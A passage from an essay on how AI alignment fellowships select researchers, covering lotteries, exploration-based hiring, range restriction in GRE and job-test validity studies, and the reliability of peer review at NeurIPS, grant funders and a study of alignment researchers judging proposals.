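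Güllich and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that people who try several things are more likely to find one that suits them. One commenter on Chan's essay, for example, was fairly mediocre in three AI safety internships before finding that interpretability was a good fit. However, Güllich and colleagues' comparisons include only people who came close to the top. A relationship within such a group can be the reverse of the one among beginners, so the comparisons don't justify preferring applicants with weak early records.

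### Drawing lots among close applicants

Traag and colleagues suggest that funders consider some randomisation, especially near the cutoff. If a programme's selectors can't tell close applicants apart, they could accept the clearly strongest, reject the clearly weakest, and draw lots among the rest.

Filling some places by lot lowers a cohort's average performance very little if the ranking is weak. If the programme in the example accepts the top 50 people on its test and draws the other 50 by lot from the next 100, its cohort's average performance falls from about 0.62 standard deviations above the pool's average to 0.60. Selectors then spend no time on distinctions they can't make. People who lose a draw are also less likely to conclude that they have no talent than people rejected on merit, and a place won by lot should impress later employers less, which might weaken the Matthew effect.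 A draw would also let the programme compare the people who got in with equally qualified people who did not.

But a lottery doesn't find more talent. It leaves the number of places unchanged, and if an extra interview would provide any useful information about the middle group, interviewing them will produce a better cohort than drawing lots. Lotteries are a sensible way to handle ties, but they matter less when fewer applicants are truly tied. One *eLife* reviewer suggested something closer to wide admission, making awards shorter and more numerous so that people have several chances to be lucky, but warned that applicants would then spend more time on applications and have less security.

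### Admitting unusual people in order to learn about them

Selectors who always choose people like their past successes never learn how anyone else would have done. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, treat hiring as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler with several slot machines can keep playing the one that has paid best so far (exploitation) or try one whose payout is uncertain (exploration). Exploring usually earns less at first, but the gambler can use what it reveals on every later turn.

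In hiring, this means scoring candidates on their expected quality plus a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose a programme knows from long experience that about 30% of its computer science graduates do well, give or take two points. It guesses that 25% of philosophy graduates would, but it has admitted so few that the true figure could be 15 points higher or lower. The top of the range is 40% for philosophers and 32% for computer scientists, so the programme admits some philosophers. If they do badly, both the estimate and the bonus shrink, and the programme goes back to admitting computer scientists. If they do well, it has found a source of talent it would have missed by relying only on past results.

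Li and colleagues built an algorithm of this kind to screen CVs and tested it on recruitment data from a Fortune 500 firm. *Hiring As Exploration* reports that it improved the quality of the candidates selected for interview, as measured by how many were eventually hired. In simulations where the quality of different kinds of applicants changed over time, algorithms that explored also learned about the changes more effectively. That could be valuable in alignment, where AI is changing which skills researchers need.

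Unlike a fellowship, the firm processed many applicants and soon knew whether each one had been hired, although this measured its interviewers' opinion and not performance in the job. A fellowship that admitted five philosophers a year would have only 20 after four years. If six of them did well, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, which is too wide a range to show whether philosophers do better or worse than computer scientists. To find out, several programmes would have to pool their results and agree on what counts as doing well.

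The exploration bonus goes to applicants about whom selectors know little, so it doesn't lower standards for everyone. An applicant with an ordinary background and a mediocre test score gets no bonus. A programme could therefore reserve a few of its existing places for exploration.

### What wide admission costs

The most practical objection is that mentors have little time. If each fellow gets an hour of a mentor's attention a week for 12 weeks, admitting 400 people instead of 100 takes an extra 3,600 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work by experienced researchers. At MATS's rate of $6,400 a month, the stipends would cost over $5 million more. In the example, the wider intake raises the number of excellent people in the final 100 from 14 to 24. Each additional one requires about 360 hours of mentoring and half a million dollars in stipends, not counting housing and computing.

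That could be worthwhile if one of the ten makes a rare, important contribution. But the calculation holds only if the programme can find enough good mentors. According to a comment on Chan's essay from late 2024, more and more people want to enter the field, while more mentors have returned to their own research. If a programme had to use weaker mentors, or give each fellow 15 minutes a week, the fellows' work would be a poorer guide to their ability and the validity of 0.5 would be too optimistic. The 300 people who are not kept also give up three months, although some will have learned skills they can use elsewhere.

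Cheaper forms of wide admission already exist, such as SPAR's part-time projects and Nanda's five-week phase. The case for admitting more people is also stronger for fellowships that leave places empty. They already have the mentors and money, and on the figures above, the best applicant they reject is only slightly less likely to be excellent than the people they accept.

Wide admission also means turning people away later, after they have moved city or left a job and a mentor has come to know them. Fellowships do little of this now: MATS and Pivotal extend 80 to 90% of the fellows who ask. If a programme of 400 did the same, it would have to support more than 300 people for another six months or longer, and it would lose most of the benefit of having seen their work.

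## What correlations among admitted people can show

Many of the disappointing results for tests and grades come from studies of people who had already been selected. At North Carolina, for example, test scores did not predict how many papers a PhD student would publish, but Hall and colleagues could follow only the students the university had admitted. The scores may be useless, or the university may have already used them to screen out applicants who would have published little. A correlation near zero fits both explanations, and we can't tell which is right without knowing how the university picked its students.

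Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, compares the problem to studying age and athletic performance using only college students. Age hardly predicts which students run fastest because they are all about the same age, even though toddlers and people in their eighties run more slowly than healthy 20-year-olds.

### Selection on a single test

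Suppose a programme admits the top 10% of applicants on a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.30 with performance in the whole pool. The standard deviation of scores among those admitted is 0.41 times the pool's. Everything else that affects performance, such as persistence or the luck of the project, varies as much as before. The test therefore accounts for less of the difference in performance among admitted people, and the correlation falls to about 0.13.

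The usual correction reverses this calculation. Psychologists call it Thorndike's Case II, after Robert Thorndike, and R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* gives an equivalent form of it:

r_u = r·U / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people selected, r_u is the correlation in the whole pool, and U is the pool's standard deviation on the test divided by that of the people selected. In the example, U is 1/0.41, or about 2.43, and the formula recovers the pool's correlation of 0.30 from the 0.128 among those selected.

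In *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, Gross and Fleischman give three conditions for the formula to work. An extra point on the test has to predict the same gain in performance at every score, performance has to vary equally widely around the prediction at every score, and the programme has to select on the test alone. If the programme admitted no low scorers, nobody can check whether the first two conditions hold at the low end of the scale.

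Correlations corrected for selection can also be too low when selection is very strict. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* simulated selection for a yes-or-no outcome, such as finishing a degree. When only 10% of applicants got in, the corrected correlations were still about 0.05 too low. Many alignment fellowships accept less than 10% of applicants.

### When one strength makes up for another

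Fellowships and graduate schools seldom select on a single test. They usually practise compensatory selection, in which excellent references can make up for a poor test score. Suppose test scores and references are uncorrelated among applicants, and each correlates 0.30 with performance. If a programme adds the two and admits the top 10% on the total, each measure correlates only about 0.07 with performance among the people admitted.

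The correlation between test scores and performance falls so far because test scores and references, which were uncorrelated in the pool, correlate at −0.71 among the people admitted. Anyone who got in with a mediocre test score must have had outstanding references, and people with outstanding references tend to do well. So the low scorers in the cohort perform nearly as well as the high scorers.

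Weissman (2019) notes in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* that people who are good at the long jump are probably also good at the 110-metre race, but that the two have a strong negative correlation among Olympic decathletes. Even mild selection can have this effect. Weissman calculates that if a programme admits the top half of its applicants, ranked on two independent, equally weighted measures, the measures will correlate at −1/(π − 1), or −0.47, among those admitted.

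The Case II correction still leaves the correlation far too low. In the example, the test scores of admitted people have 76% of the pool's standard deviation, so U is only 1.31, and the formula raises the correlation from 0.07 to about 0.09, while the true figure is 0.30. A researcher who saw that most of the spread remained might reasonably think range restriction was a minor problem. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that researchers often use this formula even when selection also depended on other things, and that the result is regularly a substantial underestimate.

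Thorndike had another formula for this situation, which works if the programme kept the total it selected on:

r_u = (r + ab(U² − 1)) / √((1 + a²(U² − 1))(1 + b²(U² − 1)))

In this version, U is the ratio of standard deviations for the total, and it is again 2.43. The correlation between the test and the total among admitted people, a, is 0.38, and the correlation between the total and performance, b, is 0.19. With these values, the formula gives 0.30.

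A researcher who has both measures for everyone admitted can also put them into one regression. As Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) point out in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, direct selection affects correlations but not regression coefficients. In the example, each measure would get its correct weight of 0.30, and about 250 people would be enough to detect it. But selectors also respond to things they never write down, such as an impression from an interview, and neither method can account for those.

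Without such records, a null result is weak evidence unless the sample is very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.07, a researcher needs about 1,500 admitted people. In the unselected pool, where the correlation is 0.30, 85 people would be enough. A fellowship that admits 120 fellows a year would need more than 12 cohorts to reach 1,500. With a single cohort, it would have about a one in eight chance of detecting that its test worked.

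### How the weights change the result

The correlations among admitted people also depend on how much weight the programme gave each measure. In every row of this table, the test and the references each have a validity of 0.30 in the pool.

| Who gets in | Correlation of test scores with performance among those admitted | Correlation of references with performance among those admitted |
|---|---|---|
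| Everyone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Top 10% on the test alone | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Top 10% on the sum of the two | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Top 10% on the sum, with the test counted twice | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The programme in the last row should give the test less weight, but it would choose worse people if it dropped the test. A researcher who studied the programme would find that references predict performance and the test doesn't, and might wrongly advise dropping it.

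Small found the same thing in simulations where programmes admitted 23% of 100,000 students. Two traits, which he called GRE score and research experience, each accounted for a quarter of the variation in performance. When the simulated admissions committees gave GRE score double weight, it had no significant correlation with performance among admitted students, and the correlation was negative among the half of them with weaker applications. Small suggests that a strong correlation among admitted people may mean that selectors gave that measure too little weight.

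This complicates the most encouraging finding from North Carolina, that referees' ratings predicted publications and test scores did not. The ratings may be better predictors, but a committee that gave test scores too much weight would have produced a similar pattern. Faculty interviews predicted poorly, but that result is also hard to interpret. The programme interviewed about 300 applicants a year and made offers to between 220 and 250, partly based on the interviews, so those who had made the worst impression were probably missing from the data.

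Studying only successful people has a similar effect. In a study that Small discusses, Levesque, Bezanson and Tremblay looked at astronomers who had won competitive postdoctoral fellowships. The astronomers' physics GRE scores varied widely, and the study found no evidence that the test could predict success. The American Astronomical Society later called on graduate programmes to drop the GRE or give it less weight. But we should expect some successful people to have low scores even when a test is moderately valid. If a test has a validity of 0.30, about a quarter of the top 5% of performers will have scored below the average of the pool. Likewise, grades could be moderately predictive in alignment even though people can name excellent researchers who had poor ones.

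### What the GRE predicts

The GRE (Graduate Record Examinations), the US graduate admissions test, has a general part covering verbal and quantitative reasoning, and separate subject-knowledge tests. The largest summary of how well it predicts success is the 2001 meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues, which also covered undergraduate grades. Each cell below gives the average correlation among enrolled students, followed by the corrected figure.

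| Outcome | Verbal | Quantitative | Subject test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate grades | 0.23, 0.34 | 0.21, 0.32 | 0.31, 0.41 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.23, 0.42 | 0.25, 0.47 | 0.30, 0.50 |
| Finishing the degree | 0.14, 0.18 | 0.14, 0.20 | 0.32, 0.39 |
| Research output | 0.07, 0.09 | 0.08, 0.11 | 0.17, 0.21 |
| Citations | 0.13, 0.17 | 0.17, 0.23 | 0.20, 0.24 |

The tests predict grades and faculty ratings quite well but research output poorly. Subject tests are the best predictors of every outcome here. Kuncel and colleagues had expected this for grades and exams because, in studies of job performance, job knowledge is more closely related to performance than general ability is.

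The large corrections for faculty ratings call for some caution. Nearly half of the rise from 0.25 to 0.47 comes from correcting for unreliable ratings, and Kuncel and colleagues based that correction on a reliability of 0.52 borrowed from studies of workplace supervisors. The figures for research output and citations come mostly or entirely from a 1966 study of applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships. The data are old, but they include applicants who did not win.

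Kuncel and colleagues argued that compensatory selection had probably not distorted their data much, because the correlation between test scores and undergraduate grades differed little from one sample to another. If some universities had let good grades make up for poor scores and others hadn't, the correlation should have varied more. But this check can only detect differences between universities. If they all let grades compensate to about the same extent, the correlation would be too low everywhere and would still vary little.

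Enrolled students had 73% of the applicants' spread on the quantitative test, close to the 76% in the example of compensatory selection. In that example, the Case II correction raised the correlation only from 0.07 to 0.09, when the true correlation was 0.30. Kuncel and colleagues' correction from 0.08 to 0.11 for research output could therefore be about right or far too small, depending on how the students were admitted. This correction is more likely to be roughly right than those for the other outcomes, because most of the people studied for research output had only applied for a fellowship.

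Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2023), in *The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes*, reached a more negative conclusion from 1,744 results in 208 studies. GRE scores accounted for 2.25% of the variation in outcomes overall and 4% of the variation in graduate grades. Of the results, 61.6% were not statistically significant. GRE scores had also become less predictive over time.

The two meta-analyses disagree less than they seem to. A test that explains 4% of the variation has a correlation of 0.20, the square root of 0.04, and Kuncel and colleagues found 0.21 and 0.23 for graduate grades before corrections. If the true correlation among enrolled students were 0.15 in every programme, which would explain 2.25% of the variation, and every study had 100 students, about two-thirds of the results would miss significance, so it is not surprising that most did. Many of these studies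 were probably too small to detect a correlation of that size, though Feldon and colleagues describe a nonsignificant result as one with no predictive value.

### Studies that found no link with research

The strongest recent evidence against the GRE comes from biomedical PhD programmes, where several studies found that scores did not predict research output. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 495 students who entered a Vanderbilt University programme between 2003 and 2011. Scores did not predict who finished, how long they took, how many first-author papers they wrote or whether they won their own grant. Scores did predict first-semester grades. With other parts of the application held equal, students who scored one standard deviation higher on the quantitative test had grades 0.16 standard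 deviations higher.

Vanderbilt's admissions process was compensatory by design. It had no minimum score, but low scorers had to excel in at least one other part of the application to be competitive. The analysis adjusted for undergraduate grades but not for letters or personal statements, so it could not account for the strengths that had got many low scorers admitted. Moneta-Koehler and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume scores would have related to outcomes in the same way among applicants who never enrolled.

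Only 271 students had data on publications, so a correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.12 in either direction. The result rules out a strong correlation among the students Vanderbilt admitted, but not a correlation of 0.07, which is how low it can be when a test has a validity of 0.30 among all applicants.

The GRE probably predicts coursework better than it predicts research, which agrees with Kuncel and colleagues' figures. But comparing its correlations with grades and publications among admitted students may exaggerate the difference, even when both come from the same students. Letters from research supervisors may predict publications well but exam results poorly. If so, admitting students with low scores because they had strong letters would weaken the GRE's correlation with publications more than its correlation with grades.

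North Carolina's students also varied less in their quantitative scores than test-takers as a whole, with a standard deviation of 17 percentile points compared with about 29. Hall and colleagues reply that their students included people with quite low scores as well as very high ones. This partly answers the objection about range, but compensatory selection can hide a correlation even when admitted people cover the full range of scores.

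In *Multi-institutional study of GRE scores as predictors of STEM PhD degree completion*, Petersen, Erenrich and colleagues (2018) followed a larger group, 1,805 science and engineering PhD students at four state universities, and found a negative relationship between scores and completion among men. Of the men in the lowest quarter on the quantitative test, 74% finished their degrees, compared with 56% of those in the highest quarter. Women's completion did not depend on their scores.

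Small's simulations show that selection can make a useful test correlate negatively with outcomes among admitted students. But selection should have had the same effect among the women, unless committees treated their scores differently. Perhaps men with high quantitative scores had better-paid jobs to leave for, although Petersen and colleagues lacked the data to test this. Finishing is also an odd measure of talent if some of the best students leave because they have good alternatives.

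Whether test scores appear to predict PhD completion can depend on how they are analyzed. Casey Miller and colleagues concluded that GRE scores do not predict who completes a physics PhD. Weissman objected that they had entered the quantitative and physics tests as separate predictors, although the two overlap heavily. He compares this to predicting people's height from their left and right shoe sizes. Neither shoe size adds much once the other is in the model, so both can look insignificant even though shoe size is a good predictor of height. When Weissman combined the two tests, using the study's own figures, the effect was about 4.5 times its standard error. Among US students, those at the 90th percentile of the combined score had about twice the odds of finishing as those at the 10th, roughly the difference between completion rates of 75% and 60%.

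Weissman's more serious objection is that the study compared students within tiers of similarly ranked departments. A student with low scores in a top department probably had excellent letters or research experience, so comparing students within a tier creates the same negative link between strengths that admission does. If committees judged applicants perfectly and sorted them finely into departments by expected success, no part of the application would predict success within a department, however informative it had been. Miller and colleagues replied with an analysis that compared students within individual departments, which in Weissman's view made the problem worse.

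### Departments that ignored the scores

The cleanest way to avoid range restriction is to admit people without looking at their scores and then see how they do. *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range* (1993) describes a psychology department that did this. Its 138 enrolled students had nearly the same spread of scores as its 204 applicants, and their GRE totals had correlations of 0.55 to 0.70 with their later performance. These correlations are much higher than usual, and higher than most of Kuncel and colleagues' corrected ones.

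However, Weissman notes that the outcome was performance in courses on statistics, assessment and research methods. One would expect a reasoning test to predict marks in statistics. The study is good evidence that range restriction can hide a strong relationship, but it covers only one department and doesn't show that the GRE predicts success in research.

*The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) examined research output among students in a separate Vanderbilt programme for underrepresented groups. The programme recorded GRE scores but ignored them in admissions, relying instead on letters, personal statements and interviews. Its students' scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. Of 32 students who entered between 2007 and 2011, 28 had completed a PhD, and they had published about as much as students Vanderbilt admitted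 in the usual way.

That is a good result for the programme's selectors, and it shows that people with very low scores can become productive scientists, but it is weaker evidence about the test. Sealy and colleagues write that their data are precise enough to rule out even mild relationships, which is hard to accept with 28 people. Students who scored 20 percentile points higher on the quantitative test wrote an estimated 15% more first-author papers, with a 95% interval from 5% fewer to 40% more. For a 60-point difference, roughly the distance from a weak score to a strong one, the estimate is 54% more papers, with an interval from 13% fewer to 2.7 times as many. The analysis also left out the four students who did not finish.

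So the two studies that avoided selecting on scores can't settle whether the GRE predicts research performance. One had a suitable sample but measured coursework, and the other measured research in too few people.

### The dispute over studies of existing staff

Psychologists who study hiring have a related disagreement, which affects most of the validity estimates that employers rely on. Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate for ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31, largely by not correcting for range restriction. Earlier meta-analyses had applied a single large correction to every study, taken from studies of applicants, where restriction can be severe. But about 80% of the studies behind such estimates are concurrent, meaning that researchers tested people who already had the job. These people had usually been hired by some other method, so the test had not directly narrowed their range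 of scores.

The argument depends on how closely the original hiring method correlated with the test. Suppose an employer hires the top 10% of applicants by its usual method and later gives its staff an ability test. If the method and the test correlate at 0.5, the staff's scores will still have 89% of the applicants' standard deviation, so little correction is needed. John Hunter had used a figure of 67% for ability tests, which would require a correlation of about 0.81. Sackett and colleagues thought a correlation that high was implausible. When there is no sound basis for estimating how much selection narrowed the range of scores, they recommend making no correction, which they call the "principle of conservative estimation".

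Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that nobody has to guess how much the range of scores was narrowed, because the standard deviations are available. About 88% of the studies behind the revised figure for ability used the General Aptitude Test Battery, whose manual reports the spread of scores in every sample. Hunter had compared those spreads with that of the whole working population. In their view it doesn't matter whether the range narrowed because employers promoted some people and dismissed others, because strong candidates turned offers down, or because people moved towards jobs that suited them. They also object to conservative estimates on principle, because a deliberately low estimate is biased.

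Hunter's comparison uses the whole working population, which varies more than the people who apply for any one job. If the applicants were already similar, part of the narrowing happened before the employer chose anyone, and correcting for that part would exaggerate how useful the test is to that employer. Sackett and Ostgaard had earlier found that applicants for particular jobs had a standard deviation about 10% smaller than the norm for the workforce. Ones and Viswesvaran accept this adjustment as a compromise. It raises the ratio from 0.67 to about 0.74, and Case II then raises the validity from 0.31 to about 0.40. Even 0.40 may be too low, because hiring rarely depends on one test alone.

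The difference between 0.31 and 0.40 matters for a programme that accepts 5% of its applicants. With a correlation of 0.40, the people it accepted would perform 0.82 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 0.64 for a correlation of 0.31. This doesn't show that ability tests rank first again, because the correlations for structured interviews and work samples might need correcting too.

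Oh and colleagues think the size of the correction should depend on the measure. In the studies they cite, employed people typically show about 70% of the unrestricted spread on cognitive tests but about 90% on personality questionnaires. In a companion article, Oh, Le and Roth argue that a substantial correction can be needed even at 90%, and they question whether hiring methods and tests are as weakly related as Sackett and colleagues assume.

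Oh and colleagues also cite older meta-analyses in which studies of applicants and of existing staff produced similar validities. If range restriction were much more severe among applicants who were later hired, their correlations should have been clearly lower. This is a fair point against treating the two kinds of study so differently, but it isn't conclusive, because existing staff may not try as hard on the test, which would also lower their correlations.

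*In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), which Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran wrote with Kulikowski, Cucina and others, continues the argument by defending the use of ability tests in both hiring and admissions. For ability tests, the adjusted figure of about 0.40 seems easier to defend than either extreme. Sackett and colleagues have a good argument against borrowing a correction from a different kind of study, but the standard deviations in the manual are direct evidence that staff were less varied than the workforce, and a 10% adjustment partly addresses the objection to that evidence.

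### Data that would decide between them

Both sides agree on the formulas, but neither has the standard deviation of test scores among people who applied to the same employer for the same job as the staff studied. A study of existing staff can't supply it, because rejected applicants never took the test. If employers gave a new test to all their applicants for a year without using the results, researchers could compare the spread of scores among applicants with the spread among those hired, and see how closely the employer's usual selection method correlated with the test. Sackett and colleagues would be right that there is little to correct if that correlation were usually below 0.5, but their critics would be right if it were often 0.8.

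Oh and colleagues propose a large public collection of applicant data for this purpose. For graduate admissions, Weissman suggests an experiment that would randomly assign volunteer departments to use or ignore GRE scores for a year, then have them switch. Researchers would compare the outcomes of students admitted under each policy, including their research and whether they finished. Miller and colleagues object that volunteer departments may be unusual. Weissman answers that this would limit how widely the results apply but would not bias the comparison between the two policies.

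Even with good applicant data, organisations that make applicants pass one hurdle before they reach the next cannot directly apply the traditional corrections. Oh and colleagues, who describe this problem, note that employers increasingly select in stages to save time and money. Large fellowships do too. For example, MATS uses a coding test to decide which applicants its mentors will see.

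## Whether judges agree about good research

Even with better data on applicants, selection methods in alignment would usually still be judged against somebody's opinion, such as a mentor's rating or an employer's decision to hire. If two experts often disagree about the same research, a study that relies on one of them will underestimate how well most selection methods work.

### How an unreliable criterion hides a good test

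Psychologists call this effect attenuation. A formula that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman gives its size:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the criterion)

The true correlation is the one a study would find if it measured later performance without random error. The table shows the correlation the study would find if it used mentors' ratings instead.

| True correlation between test and performance | Observed, if the ratings have a reliability of 0.8 | Observed, if the ratings have a reliability of 0.3 |
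|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

A good test checked against the less reliable ratings shows the same correlation, 0.27, as a mediocre test checked against the more reliable ones. The programme also needs more data when ratings are less reliable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a test with a true correlation of 0.5, it needs about 37 fellows if the reliability is 0.8 and about 100 if it is 0.3.

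Noise in the final ratings makes it harder to find out that the test works, but doesn't make the test any worse at choosing people. If the selection method is itself an expert's opinion, however, the selection scores are noisy too, and the formula needs a second square root for their reliability. If admission ratings and final ratings both have a reliability of 0.3, they can't correlate above 0.3, however good the experts' judgement is on average. The noise in the admission ratings also makes selection itself worse, because the programme has to choose people based on one unreliable opinion.

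### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Averaging several judges' ratings cancels much of the error if their errors are independent. When one judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.3, the average of four judges' ratings has a reliability of 0.63, and the average of ten has slightly more than 0.8. Asking one mentor ten questions is less reliable than asking ten judges, because one overall impression may shape all ten answers.

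As with the panel of advisers earlier, averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that both accept the papers with the most references. Their decisions would be wrong even though they agreed perfectly. Correcting for unreliability would change nothing, and a test that predicted the committees' decisions would only be predicting which papers had long reference lists.

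Cortes and Lawrence therefore warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. If judges are going to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that they don't all reject the same kind of paper. This is another reason for a fellowship to recruit mentors who disagree.

### Two committees, the same papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2014. They sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two committees that worked independently. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference had more than five times as many submissions, and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The 2021 committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

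| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged by both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers accepted by only one committee | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

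With different reviewers, the conference would have replaced about half of its accepted papers. Many of these papers were close calls. In 2021, committees could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and disagreement fell from 23% to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for these marks. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the shared papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had taken their highest-scoring papers, a correlation of 0.59 would have put six or seven on both lists. The people choosing also considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience, which may be more a matter of taste. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective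 conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

Alignment fellowships are far more selective than NeurIPS, which accepted about a quarter of its submissions. If two committees whose scores correlated at 0.59 each chose the top 5% of the same applicants, only about 30% of one committee's choices would also be on the other's list.

The 2014 data also suggest that agreement within a committee exaggerates how far experts agree. After adjusting for how harshly each reviewer marked, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half of the remaining variation in scores was common to everyone who reviewed a paper and half was individual opinion. If those individual opinions were independent, the average scores of two three-reviewer committees should correlate at about 0.75. They correlated at only 0.55, possibly because reviewers on the same committee discussed the paper and influenced each other. In 2021,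 discussion and authors' replies raised the correlation between the two committees' scores only from 0.575 to 0.586.

Time pressure and unfamiliarity with the work can't fully explain these disagreements. Beygelzimer and colleagues also surveyed people who had submitted papers in 2021, and found that when co-authors ranked papers they had written together, they disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

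### Whether higher-scoring papers had more influence

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

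Some of that difference comes from range restriction, since accepted papers all had fairly high scores. If scores and citations were related equally strongly at every level, the result for rejected papers would imply a correlation of about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed correlation of 0.05 is about two standard errors lower, so the reviewers were probably worse at ranking strong papers, but by less than the raw figures suggest. Cortes and Lawrence could not trace nearly half of the rejected papers, and many of those may have had low scores and no citations. If so, the true correlation among rejected papers would be higher than 0.22.

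Two other questions on the review form predicted citations better. Among accepted papers, citations correlated at 0.16 with reviewers' guesses about whether a paper could have a major impact, and at 0.25 with their confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers are also more likely to cite. Reviewers seem to have noticed something useful that the quality score didn't capture. But they also made some large mistakes, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

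### How far grant reviewers agree

Grant reviewers judge plans for research, which is closer to what fellowship selectors do. In a 2018 study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers assessed 25 cancer research applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), following the agency's usual procedure. On average, two reviewers' scores were no closer when they rated the same application than when they rated different ones. However, all 25 applications had eventually won funding, some after revision, so the study lacked the weak applications that reviewers might have agreed about.

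Larger collections of reviews show more agreement. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites a study of nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and another of 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between proposals, was between 0.18 and 0.37 at the NSF and between 0.38 and 0.55 in Austria. If a fellowship's final ratings were this reliable, even a perfect test would correlate with them at only 0.42 to 0.74.

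Like the conference reviewers, grant reviewers agree more easily about what to reject. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether a poorer application was good enough to fund, but only 33–35% of the time for the best applications. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. The gap between poorer and better applications depends partly on where the threshold was. Applications needed a score better than 2, where 1 was excellent, so reviewers who gave a 3 and a 4 both rejected the application, while reviewers who gave a 1 and a 2 disagreed about funding it. The scores themselves differed more for poorer applications.

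Reviewers may still be able to recognise a few outstanding proposals. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which those scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations. According to a reanalysis, nearly all of this predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. Among applications in the top 20%, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. This is more encouraging than the NeurIPS results for finding rare contributions, but the Matthew effect may account for some of the predictive power.

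### Whether less settled fields agree less

In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon found that economists agreed with each other about grant proposals roughly as much as physicists did. If shared standards make experts agree, the physicists should have agreed more. The study had new reviewers assess 150 proposals that the NSF had already judged, 50 each in solid-state physics, chemical dynamics and economics. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the NSF's decisions, whereas coin tosses would have reversed half.

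Stephen Cole's *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (1983) divides every science into a core of results that its members take for granted and a frontier where they do new work. Physics has a much larger core than sociology, but Cole found no systematic difference in agreement at the frontier. Settled results help physicists teach students and check calculations, but reviewers can't use them to determine which of two new ideas will work.

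Lowell Hargens, another sociologist, disagreed. Social science journals reject a much larger share of submissions than physics journals do, and Hargens argued that this reflects weaker agreement, not just a shortage of space. More recent evidence doesn't settle the question. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined how research area and reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other related to disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Most of the effects were small.

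Cole's argument makes it less surprising that alignment researchers disagree about new ideas, but it may not fully apply to them. Funders usually send a proposal to specialists in its area. Two economists reviewing a proposed study of wages have been trained in similar methods, even if they disagree about its value. In alignment, some of the deepest disagreements are between people working on different approaches, and a study in which reviewers judge only work on their own approach would miss these disagreements.

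### How ten alignment researchers judged 135 proposals

The most direct evidence from alignment comes from TASTE, the test of whether AI models can choose between safety research proposals. To build it, Baig and colleagues had to find out whether people agreed on such choices. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety.

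Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They had about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other.

| Judgements compared with those of other researchers | Agreement on which proposal was better |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
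| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so these researchers' first impressions agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion helped only when the researcher was also strongly confident. Averaging two researchers' first scores did not help either, giving 57% agreement compared with 59% for one confident researcher. This suggests that adding judges may not fix the problem, although the result rests on only 44 comparisons.

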